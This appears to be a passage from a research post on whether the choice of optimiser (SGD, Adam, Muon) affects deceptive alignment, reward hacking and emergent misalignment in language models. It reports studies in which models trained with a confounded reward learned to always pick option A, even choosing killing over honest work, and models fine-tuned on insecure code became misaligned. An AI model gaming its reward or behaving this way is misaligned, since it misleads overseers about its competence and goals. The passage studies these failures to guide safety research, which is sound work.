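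In this simple case, Adam continues to correct the substitute goal after SGD has almost stopped doing so. But Adam also enlarges other weak gradients, including any that increase the model's knowledge of its training or extend its goal to the long term. The calculation weakens one reason to expect deception to develop first, but it doesn't show that the intended goal would develop first instead.

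The simplicity argument is harder to connect to the experiments. Adam and Muon have less simplicity bias than SGD in the sense that they learn weaker patterns earlier, but Hubinger uses "simplicity" to mean how little information it takes to specify a model. A network could learn weak patterns early and still end up with a goal that is easy to specify, so the toy experiments are not evidence that Muon makes deception less likely.

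Hubinger also cites work by Mingard and colleagues in which networks trained by gradient descent resembled random networks that happened to fit the data. If that held generally, the update rule would make little difference to the result. The speed argument concerns how much computation a finished model needs and gives no particular reason to expect Adam and Muon to differ.

### A reward that fits two rules

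Two searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no experiment that compared optimisers on goal misgeneralisation in agents or on emergent misalignment, though one may exist elsewhere. Some existing experiments could be adapted to make this comparison.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right on every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. It then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

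After training on questions where A was always correct, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. After training on the same questions with the options shuffled, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, also fell from 82% to 31% accuracy when A was always correct in training, but larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems.

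Some models still calculated the correct number but then answered A. An automatic check of the numbers found this in 19% of answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, while a second language model, used to judge the reasoning, found it in 66%. The frequency is therefore uncertain, but some of the lost accuracy did not come from lost mathematical ability.

Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The smaller Qwen model chose killing in 84% of its answers when this was option A, and never when it was option B. This shows that the model had learned a habit of choosing A, not a preference for killing. After 200 further training steps on shuffled maths questions, which no longer rewarded this habit, the model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A.

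The paper neither names nor varies the optimiser. A researcher could repeat the experiment with AdamW, Muon and SGD, starting from the same model and showing it the questions in the same order, and compare how often the trained models choose A at equal training reward. This would work best with models that learn to always choose A in only some runs, because the optimiser has little room to matter if a model learns this in every run or in none. A difference between optimisers would show that the optimiser can affect which of two rules a language model learns. But always choosing A is closer to a habit than a goal, so agents such as those in the mazes would test goals better.

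### Misalignment after the task is learned

A comparison of optimisers on emergent misalignment would also have to account for when the effect appears. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence, and had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if its scores were significantly worse than the secure-code copy's.

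Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others with one seed. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early could avoid significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

A faster optimiser might therefore be the only one to have produced misalignment after a fixed number of steps, even if a slower one would produce it later.

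Comparing the models at equal task performance might not solve the problem. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had fully learned the task by step 8 of 40 without significant misalignment, but by the end its alignment score was 4.4 points below that of the copy trained on secure code. Since the task score did not separate these two stages of a single run, it could not reliably match models trained with different optimisers either.

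Training loss may be a better guide than the task score, because it can keep falling after the score has levelled off. In most of the cases that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues examined, misalignment increased as training loss fell, although in some the loss also levelled off early. The safest comparison would track misalignment throughout training for each optimiser at several learning rates, because the rate matters a great deal by itself. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance and about three quarters of the misalignment disappeared.

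Timing doesn't explain every case. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. No stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance. They suggest that bad medical advice is already close to the harmful behaviour that their test measures, so a model learns both together. The insecure-code task would therefore be a better test of whether an optimiser affects how far a narrow lesson spreads.

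These tests measure what models write, which is only indirect evidence of what they would pursue as agents. All three fine-tuning studies used LoRA. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, LoRA narrowed the gap between Adam and Muon, apparently by limiting how strongly fine-tuning changes the model. If a comparison using LoRA found no difference, it would therefore need to be repeated with all the weights trained.
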